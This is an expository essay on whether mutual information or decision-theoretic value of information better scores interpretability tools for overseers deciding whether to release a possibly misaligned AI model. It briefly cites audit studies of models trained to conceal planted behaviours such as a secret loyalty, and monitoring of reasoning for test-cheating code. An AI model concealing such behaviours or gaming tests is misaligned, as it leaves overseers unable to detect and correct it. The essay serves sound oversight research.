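# Is Mutual Information the Right Measure of How Well Humans Understand an AI System?

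## What is being measured: an overseer, a system and a decision

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs. It produces lists of the words that most influenced an answer, readings of a model's internal activity, and plain-language descriptions of how a model tends to behave, among other things. The people who build these tools usually say that they improve understanding. Several research groups have measured the improvement with mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. It measures, in bits, how much an observer learns about one thing by seeing another. Whether this is the right measure matters most to an overseer, the person or team that must decide what to do with an AI system with limited knowledge of it.

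Suppose an overseer has to judge a new model and has money for only one tool. Two vendors each promise a better understanding of the model. One sells a long, accurate report on hundreds of the model's internal features. The other sells a tool that gives a single warning, sometimes wrongly, and is meant to do so when the model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The overseer needs a common scale to compare the two.

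*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has already staged a contest of this kind. It planted one of 14 unwelcome behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, in each of 56 language models and trained the models not to disclose it. An AI agent then investigated each model, using ordinary chat and at most one extra tool, and submitted ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. Adding a tool that used a second model to write many text openings for the target model to continue raised the figure to 58.0%. Adding one that pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty lowered it to 22.3%. Some tools that produced good evidence in standalone tests did not help the investigator.

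That last result is less odd than it sounds, because "understanding" has more than one meaning here. An overseer may know facts about a system, such as what its training data contained or which features respond to which words. An overseer may be able to predict what the system will do on the next prompt. Or an overseer may make good decisions about whether to release the system, restrict it or send it back for retraining. An overseer can easily have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. Someone who correctly predicts 999 of a model's next 1,000 answers can still miss the one that reveals a hidden loyalty. With one good alarm, an overseer can act sensibly while knowing almost nothing about how the system works. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, complain that researchers often score explanations on faithfulness to the model, or on whether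 users can predict its output, and neglect the decisions that explanations are supposed to improve. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experimental studies of people making decisions with AI help, in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve decision quality.

### Counting bits

Write S for whatever the overseer wants to know and V for a signal, which is anything the overseer observes before deciding: an output, an explanation, a flag. The entropy of S is the average number of bits needed to remove all uncertainty about it:

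H(S) = Σ p(s) log₂(1/p(s)), summed over the possible values s.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has none. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) derives the entropy formula by counting messages. If letters arrive at random with known frequencies, and each letter has entropy H, there are roughly 2^(N × H) plausible messages of N letters, so a reader who sees which one arrived gains N × H bits.

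A signal usually leaves some uncertainty behind. The conditional entropy H(S|V) is the entropy that remains after the observer has seen V, averaged over everything V might turn out to be. Mutual information is the difference:

I(S;V) = H(S) − H(S|V).

A fair coin has landed out of an observer's sight, and a witness who is right three times in four reports heads or tails. The report reduces the observer's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.811 bits, the uncertainty of a coin weighted 75–25, so the witness has supplied 0.189 bits.

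An overseer who is choosing a tool does not start from nothing, though, and what matters is how much the tool adds to what the overseer already has. Conditional mutual information covers this case. With W for the existing knowledge,

I(S;V|W) = H(S|W) − H(S|V,W).

If a second witness only repeats the first, this is zero. If the second watched the coin independently and is just as reliable, it is 0.143 bits, a little less than the first witness gave, because the first had already removed some of the uncertainty. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, score explanations by how much information they add about a model's prediction, given the user's own summary of the case. The same explanation can therefore score high for a novice and low for a specialist.

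These formulas can't be applied until someone specifies what the information is about. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) distinguishes the information an explanation carries about the model's input from the information it carries about the model's result, and treats more of either as better. A metric catalogued in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also uses the mutual information between input and explanation, but treats less as better because a good explanation should leave out needless detail. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explicitly sets the target as a two-way label for the model's behaviour. Its score is the share of the label's entropy that the five most important highlighted words remove.

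### A probability distribution over what?

Entropy and mutual information are defined on probability distributions. Calculating entropy requires a list of possible states and a probability for each. Calculating mutual information with a signal also requires the probability of each reading in each state. These probabilities are easy to interpret for a coin, but it is less obvious what they describe for a single finished model, whose properties are already fixed.

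Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, stress that Shannon's theory presupposes a known random source. They quote the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who was content to apply it to a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply it to a novel. Kolmogorov's own measure of the information in an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, which needs no distribution. That would suit a single model, but it measures the model's complexity, while a tool is supposed to reduce the overseer's uncertainty about whether the model is misaligned. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if each message is enormously complex. Since the model is either misaligned or not, the overseer's uncertainty on that point is also at most 1 bit, however many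 parameters the model has.

There are a few workable ways to supply the distribution. The one that fits the decision best is to use the overseer's degrees of belief as the probabilities. The overseer estimates what fraction of the systems this training process might have produced would be misaligned, given what the overseer has seen so far. Two careful people may give different estimates, and the number of bits will then differ too.

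A collection of test models can stand in for the possible systems. In the AuditBench set, each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models, so an investigator who draws a model at random starts with log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, of uncertainty about which behaviour it hides. Trials on these models can then provide the signal's error rates. Every model in the set has a flaw, so an overseer who uses those error rates still has to get the probability of a flaw from another source.

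The distribution can also be over cases instead of systems. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) holds the model fixed and varies the prompts and outputs to study how much a model's written reasoning reveals about, for example, whether its code cheats on a test. The probabilities are then frequencies that anyone can estimate by running the model many times. But the information is about whether a particular output is bad, so an overseer who must approve or reject the whole system needs a further step to draw a conclusion about the system.

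### What a signal is worth

A decision problem consists of a set of actions, a set of possible states, a probability for each state, and a payoff u(a,s) for taking action a in state s. Guo and colleagues express an alignment audit as a decision problem. Each state is a model trained on data with a particular bias, the researcher's action is to name a bias, and the payoff is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

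Without a signal, the best the overseer can do is pick the action with the highest expected payoff. With a signal, the overseer can wait for the reading, revise the probabilities and then pick. The value of information is the rise in the best achievable expected payoff:

VOI(V) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a,S) | V] ] − maxₐ E[u(a,S)].

The value of a reading is never negative for someone who revises probabilities correctly, because they can ignore a useless reading. Real investigators do not always do this, as the 22.3% figure in AuditBench suggests.

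The coin shows how this differs from counting bits. Suppose a correct call pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. Guessing without a witness earns 0.5 on average and following one witness earns 0.75, so the first witness is worth 0.25. The second, independent witness is worth nothing, a result that *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) sets as an exercise for students. If the witnesses agree, the caller does what the first report already recommended. If they disagree, the odds are even again, so either call is equally good. The second report adds 0.143 bits but never improves the choice. With other payoffs it might, for example if the caller could decline the bet when the witnesses disagreed.

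A signal that reveals the state exactly has the highest value any signal can have, because it lets the overseer take the best action in every state. Its worth is the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = E[ maxₐ u(a,S) ] − maxₐ E[u(a,S)].

For the coin, the EVPI is 0.5. This figure is useful before anyone compares tools, because a tool that costs more than the EVPI is not worth buying, however good it is.

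Two more terms, rate and distortion, come from the study of lossy compression, where a description may drop detail as long as the result is close enough to the original. The rate of a description is the number of bits it contains. Its distortion is the average harm from the errors people make by relying on it. A one-page summary of a model has a low rate, but its distortion depends on what the reader uses it for. Relying on the summary may be harmless when writing a press release and disastrous when making a safety decision. Rate–distortion theory is the study of how few bits are enough to keep distortion tolerable.

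### The release decision

We can test these measures against each other on a small invented case. An overseer must release or withhold a system that has a 1% chance of being misaligned. Releasing an aligned system has a value of +1, releasing a misaligned one has a value of −200, and withholding has a value of 0 whether or not the system is aligned.

| Action | System aligned (99%) | System misaligned (1%) | Expected payoff |
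|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +1 | −200 | −1.01 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected payoff of releasing is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01, so an overseer with no further information withholds the system even though it is almost certainly fine. Releasing becomes the better choice when the chance of misalignment falls below 1 in 201, just under half a per cent. A signal therefore has value only if at least one of its possible readings can bring the overseer's estimate below that threshold.

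With perfect information, the overseer releases the system in the 99% of cases where it is aligned and withholds it in the rest. The expected payoff is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. Without that information, the overseer never releases the system and gets 0, so the EVPI is 0.99. All of that gain comes from releasing aligned systems, because the overseer was already avoiding the disaster by withholding every system.

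The entropy of "misaligned or not" is 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.081 bits, less than a twelfth of the entropy of a fair coin toss. *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) lists as a basic property of mutual information that nobody can learn more about a variable than their initial uncertainty about it. So a report with thousands of bits about the model's internal features can supply at most 0.081 bits about whether the model is misaligned, which is the question the overseer has to settle.

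The entropy of 0.081 does not depend on the payoffs, but the EVPI does. If the loss from releasing a misaligned system were 50 instead of 200, the expected payoff of releasing blind would be 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. The overseer would then release by default, and the EVPI would drop to 0.50.

Three measures are candidates for scoring the overseer's tools on this problem. Mutual information is the number of bits by which a tool's output reduces the overseer's uncertainty about whether the system is misaligned, out of a possible 0.081. The value of information is the amount by which that output raises the best expected payoff, out of a possible 0.99. Rate–distortion theory gives the fewest bits a description of the system can carry while keeping the average loss from relying on it within a limit the overseer sets.

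## The case for mutual information

People can score a tool in bits without first agreeing on payoffs. The loss of 200 in the release decision is an invented figure, and people would dispute any real one. A developer and a regulator looking at the same model would assign different losses to the same mistake, and next year's overseer may face a decision that nobody has thought of yet. Calculating mutual information requires only the probabilities. Suppose a tool flags nine in ten misaligned systems and wrongly flags one in ten aligned ones. If 1% of systems are misaligned, the flag supplies 0.025 of the available 0.081 bits. This figure doesn't depend on the loss from a bad release, so one laboratory can publish it and another that shares the 1% estimate can use it.

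Mutual information also doesn't depend on the form of the signal. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) states as a theorem that if a reversible map turns one signal into another, the two carry the same information about the state. An audit report has as many bits in a lossless French translation as in the English original, and a risk reading has as many on a scale of 0 to 100 as on a scale of 0 to 1. (The same change of scale, from 0–1 to 0–100, multiplies average squared error by 10,000.) By the same theorem, an encrypted report keeps all its bits, although a reader who can't decrypt it learns nothing from it.

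Bits also add up. The chain rule gives the total from two signals:

I(S;V₁,V₂) = I(S;V₁) + I(S;V₂|V₁).

The two coin witnesses together supply 0.189 + 0.143 = 0.332 bits, whichever speaks first. Questions can be split in the same way as signals. Suppose a misaligned system can have any of 14 equally likely flaws. The overseer's uncertainty is then 0.081 bits about whether the system is misaligned, plus 0.01 × log₂ 14 = 0.038 bits about which flaw it has if it is. An evaluator can score progress on each part separately and add the results. In 1948 Shannon required measures of uncertainty to split in this way. He proved that entropy is the only such measure, up to the choice of unit, that also varies smoothly with the probabilities and grows with the number of equally likely options.

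### Processing never adds information

Suppose a second signal T depends on the state only through a first signal V, as a summary depends on the report it condenses. The data processing inequality then holds:

I(S;T) ≤ I(S;V).

If the coin witness talks to a clerk who mishears one report in four, the clerk's note is right 62.5% of the time and carries 0.046 bits, down from 0.189. No later processing of the note can recover the lost information. Likewise, a plain-language account of a model's internal activity can't contain more information about the model than the activity did. But the inequality applies only when V is the sole source, so a summariser who has also seen the training data can add information.

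Recent theoretical work uses this property to prove limits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers a designer who knows the true reward function r\* and sends a message M of k bits to an AI agent, which builds its own version r̂ from the message. Since r̂ depends on r\* only through M,

k ≥ H(M) ≥ I(M;r̂) ≥ I(r\*;r̂).

Whatever the training method, the designer has to send at least 1,000 bits for the agent's version to share 1,000 bits of mutual information with the true one.

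*The Query Channel* (2026) applies similar reasoning to explanations that people obtain by hiding parts of an input and watching how the model's output changes. The number of bits needed to identify which k of d features matter is log₂ of the number of possible choices, or about 26 bits for 5 words out of 100. If each query revealed at most a tenth of a bit, no method could reliably find the five words in fewer than about 260 queries. An overseer can use a limit like this to rule out some promises by arithmetic alone, before buying anything.

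### Where a bit is exactly what a signal is worth

There is a decision problem in which the value of a signal equals its mutual information with the state. Ask the overseer for a probability q(s) for each state instead of an action, and when the truth comes out pay log₂ q(s) for the state that occurred. The best possible payment is 0, for having been certain and right. The expected payment without a signal is

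Σ p(s) log₂ q(s).

Honest reporting, q = p, maximises this, because any other report lowers it by Σ p(s) log₂(p(s)/q(s)), which is never negative. So the best achievable payoff is −H(S). An overseer who sees V first can achieve −H(S|V) on average, by the same argument applied to each reading. The value of the signal is the difference:

VOI(V) = H(S) − H(S|V) = I(S;V).

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents mutual information as one example of a general definition of the value of information. In another example, the payoff is squared error and the value of the signal is the reduction in variance. Mutual information therefore belongs to the rival family of payoff-based measures, and anyone who scores tools in bits has chosen a payoff, the logarithmic score. There is a good case for using it in oversight. If a system turns out to be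 misaligned, an overseer who gave misalignment a 1% chance loses 6.6 bits, one who gave it 0.01% loses 13.3, and one who called it impossible has an infinite loss. Such a heavy penalty for false certainty makes sense if the overseer's job is to publish a risk estimate that many other people will act on, for purposes the overseer can't foresee.

John Kelly of Bell Labs found a second such problem in 1956, in gambling. Kelly's gambler bets repeatedly, reinvests the winnings and wants the bankroll to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Take even-money bets on a fair coin, with a tip from the witness who is right three times in four. Staking everything leads to ruin at the first wrong tip. The best stake turns out to be half the bankroll on the side the witness names, so that a win multiplies the bankroll by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The average growth per bet, in doublings,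 is

0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.189,

which is the witness's mutual information with the coin. After 100 bets with 75 wins, the bankroll has grown about 480,000-fold. Without tips it would not grow at all.

The second witness was no help to a caller who gets one point per correct call, but gives the gambler the full 0.143 bits. When the two witnesses agree, they are right 90% of the time, and the gambler bets 80% of the bankroll. When they disagree, the gambler doesn't bet. The bankroll's average growth rises to 0.332 doublings per round.

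The two results are really one. A gambler who divides the whole bankroll among the outcomes, putting a share b(s) on outcome s at odds o(s), sees it multiplied by b(s) × o(s). The logarithm of that product is log b(s) + log o(s). The odds term is the same with or without the tip, so the gain comes entirely from log b(s), and that is the logarithmic score again. (Staking half on heads at even money has the same effect as putting 75% on heads and 25% on tails.)

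Both problems let the decision-maker respond to every small change in belief. An overseer is in roughly the gambler's position if they run thousands of small deployments and widen access a little whenever their confidence rises. But an overseer who must release or withhold a single system makes one choice between two options, and can't adjust it to every small change in belief.

### Scoring explanations in bits

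Interpretability researchers mostly adopted mutual information for its convenience, without appealing to either result. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, wanted a number for intuitive understanding. They reasoned that people who understand a model will reproduce its answers quickly and accurately, and proposed the information transfer rate:

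ITR = I(human answers; model answers) / t,

where t is the average response time, so that the unit is bits per second. They hired online workers to judge whether 1,024 film reviews were positive or negative. The workers saw each review either as plain text or with three words highlighted, the ones that mattered most to a simple text classifier. Two methods chose the highlights. LIME deletes words at random and records how the classifier's output changes, while COVAR looks for words whose presence goes along with a particular output. The workers never saw the classifier's own answer.

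The rate was 0.020 bits per second with plain text, 0.045 with LIME and 0.072 with COVAR. Average response time fell from 8.91 seconds with plain text to 6.66 with COVAR. Multiplying rate by time shows that each answer shared roughly 0.18 bits with the classifier's answer with plain text and 0.48 with COVAR. Most of the gain therefore came from closer agreement rather than speed. In a second task, sorting books into nine categories, COVAR raised the rate from 0.156 to 0.189, while randomly chosen highlights lowered it by 4.5%.

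But people can come to agree with a model because the highlights steer them towards its answer, mistakes included. Schmidt and Biessmann checked for this by dividing the transfer rate by the same rate computed against the true labels. Response time cancels out, leaving the ratio of the information shared with the model to the information shared with the truth. For film reviews the ratio was 0.713 with plain text and 1.215 with COVAR, which they took as a sign that the workers trusted the classifier too much. COVAR had the best score for understanding, but it also steered people most towards the model's answers. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) objects that even this ratio measures agreement, not reliance. It suggests letting participants choose, for each task, whether to answer themselves or hand over to the model.

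Explanations often work with a simplified version of the input. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) measured how much information this version shares with the original input and with the model's output. They wanted it to share little with the original, which is the metric included in *Unifying VXAI*. They wanted its mutual information with the output to be high, as a sign of fidelity. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists this second quantity in its online catalogue of metrics as a measure of correctness and completeness.

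Their own test gives reason for caution. They used LIME to explain one answer from a decision tree that identifies which of 12 copyists wrote a sample from a twelfth-century Bible.

| Version of the input | Information shared with the original input | Information shared with the tree's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 8.80 | 0.49 |
| Three random features overwritten with a nonsense value | 3.70 | 0.51 |
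| Each feature grouped into ranges | 0.92 | 0.41 |

The 0.51 can't be right, because the overwritten features come from the originals. By the data processing inequality, they can't contain more information about the tree's answers than the originals do, so the excess must be estimation error. The ranking did not match the quality of the explanations either. When three features were overwritten, LIME's explanation presented evidence for the tree's answer as evidence against it. Grouping the features into ranges gave the lowest score, but LIME's explanation was then closer to the tree's real rules. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez concluded that the score may not track how inaccurate an explanation is. They meant their metrics to shortlist explanations for user studies, not to replace the studies.

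*Measuring Information in Text Explanations* examined what such scores respond to. The explanations were for decisions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They consisted of words highlighted by people and short justifications written by ChatGPT. Language models turned each text into a list of 1,024 or 1,536 numbers, called an embedding, and the study used these to estimate mutual information. It then compared the estimates with simple measures of textual similarity and with another language model's ratings of each explanation's reasoning, clarity and relevance.

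For ChatGPT's justifications, similarity in wording and meaning accounted for 60% of the variation in the input score with one embedding and 57% with another, while ratings of reasoning accounted for about 5%. So an explanation got a high input score largely by resembling the text it explained. The score for information about the answer was more weakly related to the other measures overall, with ratings of reasoning accounting for between 4% and 21% of its variation, depending on the embedding. Justifications that rated higher for coherence and clarity scored higher with one embedding, lower with another and no differently with a third. A reversible change of representation does not alter mutual information, but embeddings are not reversible, and here the choice of embedding could change the sign of the result.

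In work from 2025 and 2026, evaluators had less to predict. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tested five small open models on questions paired with a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training. Evaluators had to predict only whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. The score was again the share of entropy removed by the top five highlighted words. When the passage was about the right subject but gave a conflicting answer, highlights chosen by hiding each word in turn typically removed about 20% of the entropy. A method based on the internal component that contributed most to the answer removed about 17%. Two widely used methods removed only about 9%, even though they had done well on standard tests of faithfulness to the model. *Enhancing Understanding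 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that the findings from this kind of score held up with three or nine highlighted words instead of five.

Sun and colleagues considered mutual information prone to overfitting, since an estimator can find patterns that hold only in the sample. They therefore also measured description length, the average number of bits needed to record the model's choices using a classifier that learns from the highlights as it goes. A pattern that does not carry over to the next case does not reduce the description length. The two scores showed similar trends, which makes the ranking of methods more believable.

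### Why the bits are hard to estimate

When the state is yes or no and the signal is a flag, an evaluator can calculate the mutual information by counting how often each of the four combinations of state and flag occurs. Counting becomes impractical when the variables have many dimensions. Dividing each of ten measurements into ten ranges already gives ten billion combinations, nearly all of which will be empty in any sample, and an embedding has a hundred times as many dimensions.

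A common way round this is to turn estimation into a matching game. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced the version called InfoNCE. Take N inputs with their N explanations and train a program to pick out, for each input, the explanation that belongs to it. The program's average loss L is low when it gives the right match a high probability. Then

I(input; explanation) ≥ log N − L.

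The better the program plays, the more information the explanations must contain. But L can't fall below zero, so the estimate can't exceed log N. If the program always finds the right match among 64 candidates, we can conclude only that the explanations contain at least 6 bits, even if they contain thousands.

This happened in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*. Its program chose among 64 candidates in most settings, which limited scores to the natural logarithm of 64, or 4.1589 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Several of its highest-scoring explanations have an input score of exactly 4.1589. Those explanations may differ greatly in how much information they carry, but the method could not measure the difference. Adding candidates raises the ceiling but requires considerably more computation, as *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive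 Learning* (2026) points out.

The estimate can also be far too low well before it reaches the ceiling. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the true value is 2 bits, the estimate can't exceed 1.19 with four candidates, even though four should in principle be enough, since log₂ 4 = 2. With 64 candidates, it still can't exceed 1.93. The paper proposes adding an option that none of the candidates is the true match. This makes the estimates much more accurate, but it did not make the resulting embeddings any better at later tasks.

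Part of the difficulty affects every method. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered estimators that give a lower bound on mutual information, valid with 99% confidence for any distribution. They proved that with N samples this bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. A thousand samples can guarantee at most about 27 bits, and guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. This is because a sample with no repeated values looks the same whether the source has roughly N² possible values or vastly more. A higher bound requires assumptions about the distribution.

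Mutual information is much easier to estimate under the right assumptions. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) shows that neural estimators can be reliable when the two variables are connected through only a few underlying factors. Foresti and colleagues compared the main families of estimator on data with known mutual information and found that none was best overall. Two neural estimators that worked directly on pairs of digit images were off by 2.3 and 3.5 nats when the true value was 5. The same two were never off by more than 0.03 nats in an easier test, which used photographs already condensed to 16 numbers each and had true values up to 2.3.

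These ceilings don't matter for the release decision, which involves few bits, but the rarity of misaligned systems does. Of the 0.081 bits of uncertainty, 0.066 come from the one system in a hundred that is misaligned. A random batch of 100 such systems has a 37% chance of containing no misaligned system, and an evaluator who saw only that batch would estimate that there was nothing to learn. Foresti and colleagues found the same kind of instability whenever a few uncommon cases account for much of the variation, and argue that changing the estimator does not fix it.

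### Convenient or complete?

None of these works argues that mutual information is a complete measure of understanding. Schmidt and Biessmann come closest. They hoped their metrics would serve as a "unified quality measure of interpretability" across tasks and models, but they needed the trust ratio to tell understanding from persuasion. *Information Theoretic Evaluation of Privacy-Leakage, Interpretability, and Transferability for Trustworthy AI* (2021) defines interpretability as the amount of information that data reveal about a chosen set of interpretable parameters, but it gives no evidence that a person who receives this information understands anything better. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* suggests that the type of information may matter as much as the amount.

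The equivalence with logarithmic scoring would be a stronger argument for mutual information, but these experiments do not rely on it. It applies to an observer who turns a signal into the best possible probabilities. Of the studies here that scored explanations, only Schmidt and Biessmann's showed them to readers and recorded their responses, and it collected labels rather than probabilities. The other scores measure what an ideal reader could have learned.

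## The case for the value of information

A tool's score in bits doesn't depend on whether a mistake would be harmless or disastrous for the overseer. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer and one of the founders of decision analysis, criticized this feature of Shannon's theory in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. He pointed out that losing all your money in the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information in that theory if they are equally probable. This suits a telephone company, which has to transmit the news either way, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to buy shares. Howard argued that a theory based only on probabilities can't describe how much uncertainty matters to a decision-maker, because it leaves out the consequences of each outcome.

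Howard's worked example is a company bidding for a contract. The job will cost the company somewhere between 0 and 1, the lowest rival bid will be somewhere between 0 and 2, and every value in each range is equally likely. The company wins if it bids less than the rival. With no further information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 0.281. Learning its own cost in advance would add only 0.010, because it would change the best bid by at most 0.25. Learning the rival's bid would add 0.281, about 27 times as much, because the company could then bid just below it or stay out. Yet if both are rounded to the nearest hundredth, there are about 100 possible costs and 200 possible rival bids, so learning the cost provides 6.6 bits and learning the rival's bid provides 7.6, only 15% more.

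### Three tools for the release decision

In the release decision, the chance of misalignment is 1% and the payoffs are +1, −200 and 0. The overseer therefore withholds by default and will release only if that chance falls below 1 in 201, or 0.498%.

Tool A describes a system's writing style in 20 bits, enough to tell about a million styles apart. Style has nothing to do with misalignment, so the chance of misalignment is still 1% after any report, the overseer still withholds, and the tool's value is 0. Defenders of mutual information can easily answer that the overseer should count only bits about misalignment. Tool A provides none, so the two measures agree in this case.

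The next two tools are a harder test, because both report directly on misalignment. Tool B flags 90% of misaligned systems and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. Tool C flags only 50% of misaligned systems but never flags an aligned one. Here is what each would do, on average, with 10,000 systems, of which 100 are misaligned:

| Reading | Misaligned systems | Aligned systems | Chance of misalignment | Total payoff from releasing them all |
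|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool B flags | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 495 − 18,000 = −17,505 |
| Tool B does not flag | 10 | 9,405 | 0.106% | 9,405 − 2,000 = +7,405 |
| Tool C flags | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0 − 10,000 = −10,000 |
| Tool C does not flag | 50 | 9,900 | 0.503% | 9,900 − 10,000 = −100 |

With Tool B, the overseer withholds the flagged systems and releases the rest, for a payoff of 7,405, or 0.74 per system. The overseer would earn 0 without it, so Tool B is worth 0.74 per system, three quarters of the EVPI of 0.99. With Tool C, the overseer withholds every system, because releasing even the unflagged ones would lose slightly more than it gained. Tool C never changes what the overseer does, so its value is 0.

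In bits, the order is reversed. The overseer starts with 0.0808 bits of uncertainty. After a flag from Tool B the uncertainty is 0.6194 bits, and after no flag it is 0.0120. Weighting these by how often each reading occurs gives

I(S;B) = 0.0808 − (0.0585 × 0.6194 + 0.9415 × 0.0120) ≈ 0.033.

A flag from Tool C leaves no uncertainty at all, and no flag leaves 0.0456 bits:

I(S;C) = 0.0808 − (0.005 × 0 + 0.995 × 0.0456) ≈ 0.035.

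So Tool C carries slightly more information about misalignment and is worth nothing.

Most of Tool C's information comes from its flag, which cannot change the overseer's decision. The flag proves that a system is misaligned and supplies 0.033 of the tool's 0.035 bits, but the overseer withholds systems by default, so only an all-clear can change the decision. Tool C's all-clear lowers the chance of misalignment from 1% to 0.503%, just short of what the overseer needs. Tool B's flags are poor evidence, since about 85% of them are false alarms, but its all-clear lowers the chance to about 0.1%, which is low enough for the overseer to release the system. That all-clear supplies only 0.009 of Tool B's 0.033 bits but all of its value.

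Guo and colleagues note that any decision problem can be rewritten as a rule for scoring stated probabilities. In the release decision, anyone who states a risk below 0.498% receives the payoff of releasing, and anyone who states a higher risk receives 0. The logarithmic score rewards correctly revising the risk from 1% to 0.503%, but this rule does not.

The mismatch between information and value does not depend on choosing numbers that make Tool C narrowly fail. A better version that caught 60% of misaligned systems, still with no false alarms, would be worth 0.19. It would carry 0.043 bits, 30% more than Tool B, but have only about a quarter of Tool B's value.

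### Tools in combination

Tool C is worthless on its own, but it can add value to another tool. Suppose the overseer already has Tool B, and the two tools' mistakes are unrelated. Tool C then catches five of the ten misaligned systems that Tool B misses. The overseer can now release 9,405 aligned systems and only 5 misaligned ones, for a payoff of 9,405 − 1,000 = 8,405. That is 0.84 per system, 0.10 more than with Tool B alone.

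Howard had found the same effect in the bidding example. Knowing both the cost and the rival's bid is worth 0.302, more than the sum of their separate values, 0.292. The joint value can also be less than the sum, as when two tools catch exactly the same systems. An evaluator therefore can't publish one value per tool and expect buyers to add them up. The same is true of bits, as the two coin witnesses showed. But a tool that carries no information about misalignment on its own is easy to recognise in bits, whereas a value of 0 may only mean that the tool has to be combined with another to be useful.

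The value of information can also guide the design of a second tool. In the coin example, a caller who already had one witness gained nothing from a second who was equally reliable. Liang then considers a second witness who leans towards whatever the first has reported. This makes the second witness valuable, because a contradiction is now stronger evidence that the first was wrong. In the best arrangement, the second witness always confirms a correct report and contradicts half of the wrong ones. A caller who switches whenever the witnesses disagree is then right 87.5% of the time, up from 75%. An overseer hiring a second reviewer might likewise prefer one who rarely objects but is nearly always right when objecting.

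### When one signal beats another for every decision

These comparisons rely on particular payoffs, but some pairs of signals can be ranked without specifying any, and the statistician David Blackwell worked out which. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) adopts a definition under which one experiment is more informative than another if a statistician can achieve with the first every pattern of expected losses that is achievable with the second. In the terms used here, signal V is more informative than signal T if V is worth at least as much as T for every set of payoffs and every prior (the probabilities held before seeing the signal).

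By Blackwell's theorem, V beats T in this sense exactly when T is a garbling of V, meaning that T can be produced by adding noise to V or dropping detail from it, without using any further information about the state.

One half of the theorem has a short proof. If T is a garbling of V, there is a random rule λ(t|v) that turns each reading v into a reading t, so that in every state s

P(t|s) = Σ λ(t|v) P(v|s), summed over the readings v.

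Let d(t) be the best action for an overseer who sees only T. A second overseer, who sees V, can imitate the first. On seeing v, the imitator draws a reading t at random with the probabilities λ(t|v), and then takes the action d(t). By the formula above, the imitator draws each t exactly as often in each state as it would have occurred anyway. Both overseers therefore have the same expected payoff,

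Σ p(s) P(t|s) u(d(t),s), summed over all states s and readings t,

whatever the prior p and the payoffs u. The overseer with V may do better by some other method, but need never do worse.

It is much harder to prove that if one signal is at least as good as another for every decision, then garbling the first can produce the second. Liang's notes give a geometric argument. Each strategy that V allows gives a list of the probabilities of each action in each state, and these lists form a convex set. If T is not a garbling of V, then T allows at least one list outside this set, and a flat surface separates that list from the set. The surface's coefficients, read as payoffs, define a decision in which T does better than V. In 1951 Blackwell proved this result only for two possible states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Seymour Sherman and Charles Stein with extending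 it to any experiment with finitely many outcomes, and gave a new proof without that restriction.

An overseer can sometimes use the theorem directly. If an assistant passes on Tool B's readings but loses a third of the flags at random, the assistant's version is a garbling and can't be better than the original for any decision. In the release decision, this loss reduces the value of the readings from 0.74 to 0.16. Mutual information gives the same ranking whenever one signal is a garbling of the other, because of the data processing inequality.

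Most pairs of signals have no such ranking, including Tools B and C. No garbling of Tool B could produce Tool C's flag, which never falls on an aligned system, so Tool C must be better for some decisions. If releasing a misaligned system lost only 10, for example, the overseer would release by default, and Tool C would be worth 0.05 compared with 0.04 for Tool B. Garbling Tool C can't produce Tool B either. An overseer could keep all of Tool C's flags and flag another 5% of systems at random to match Tool B's false alarms, but that would catch only 52.5% of misaligned systems instead of 90%.

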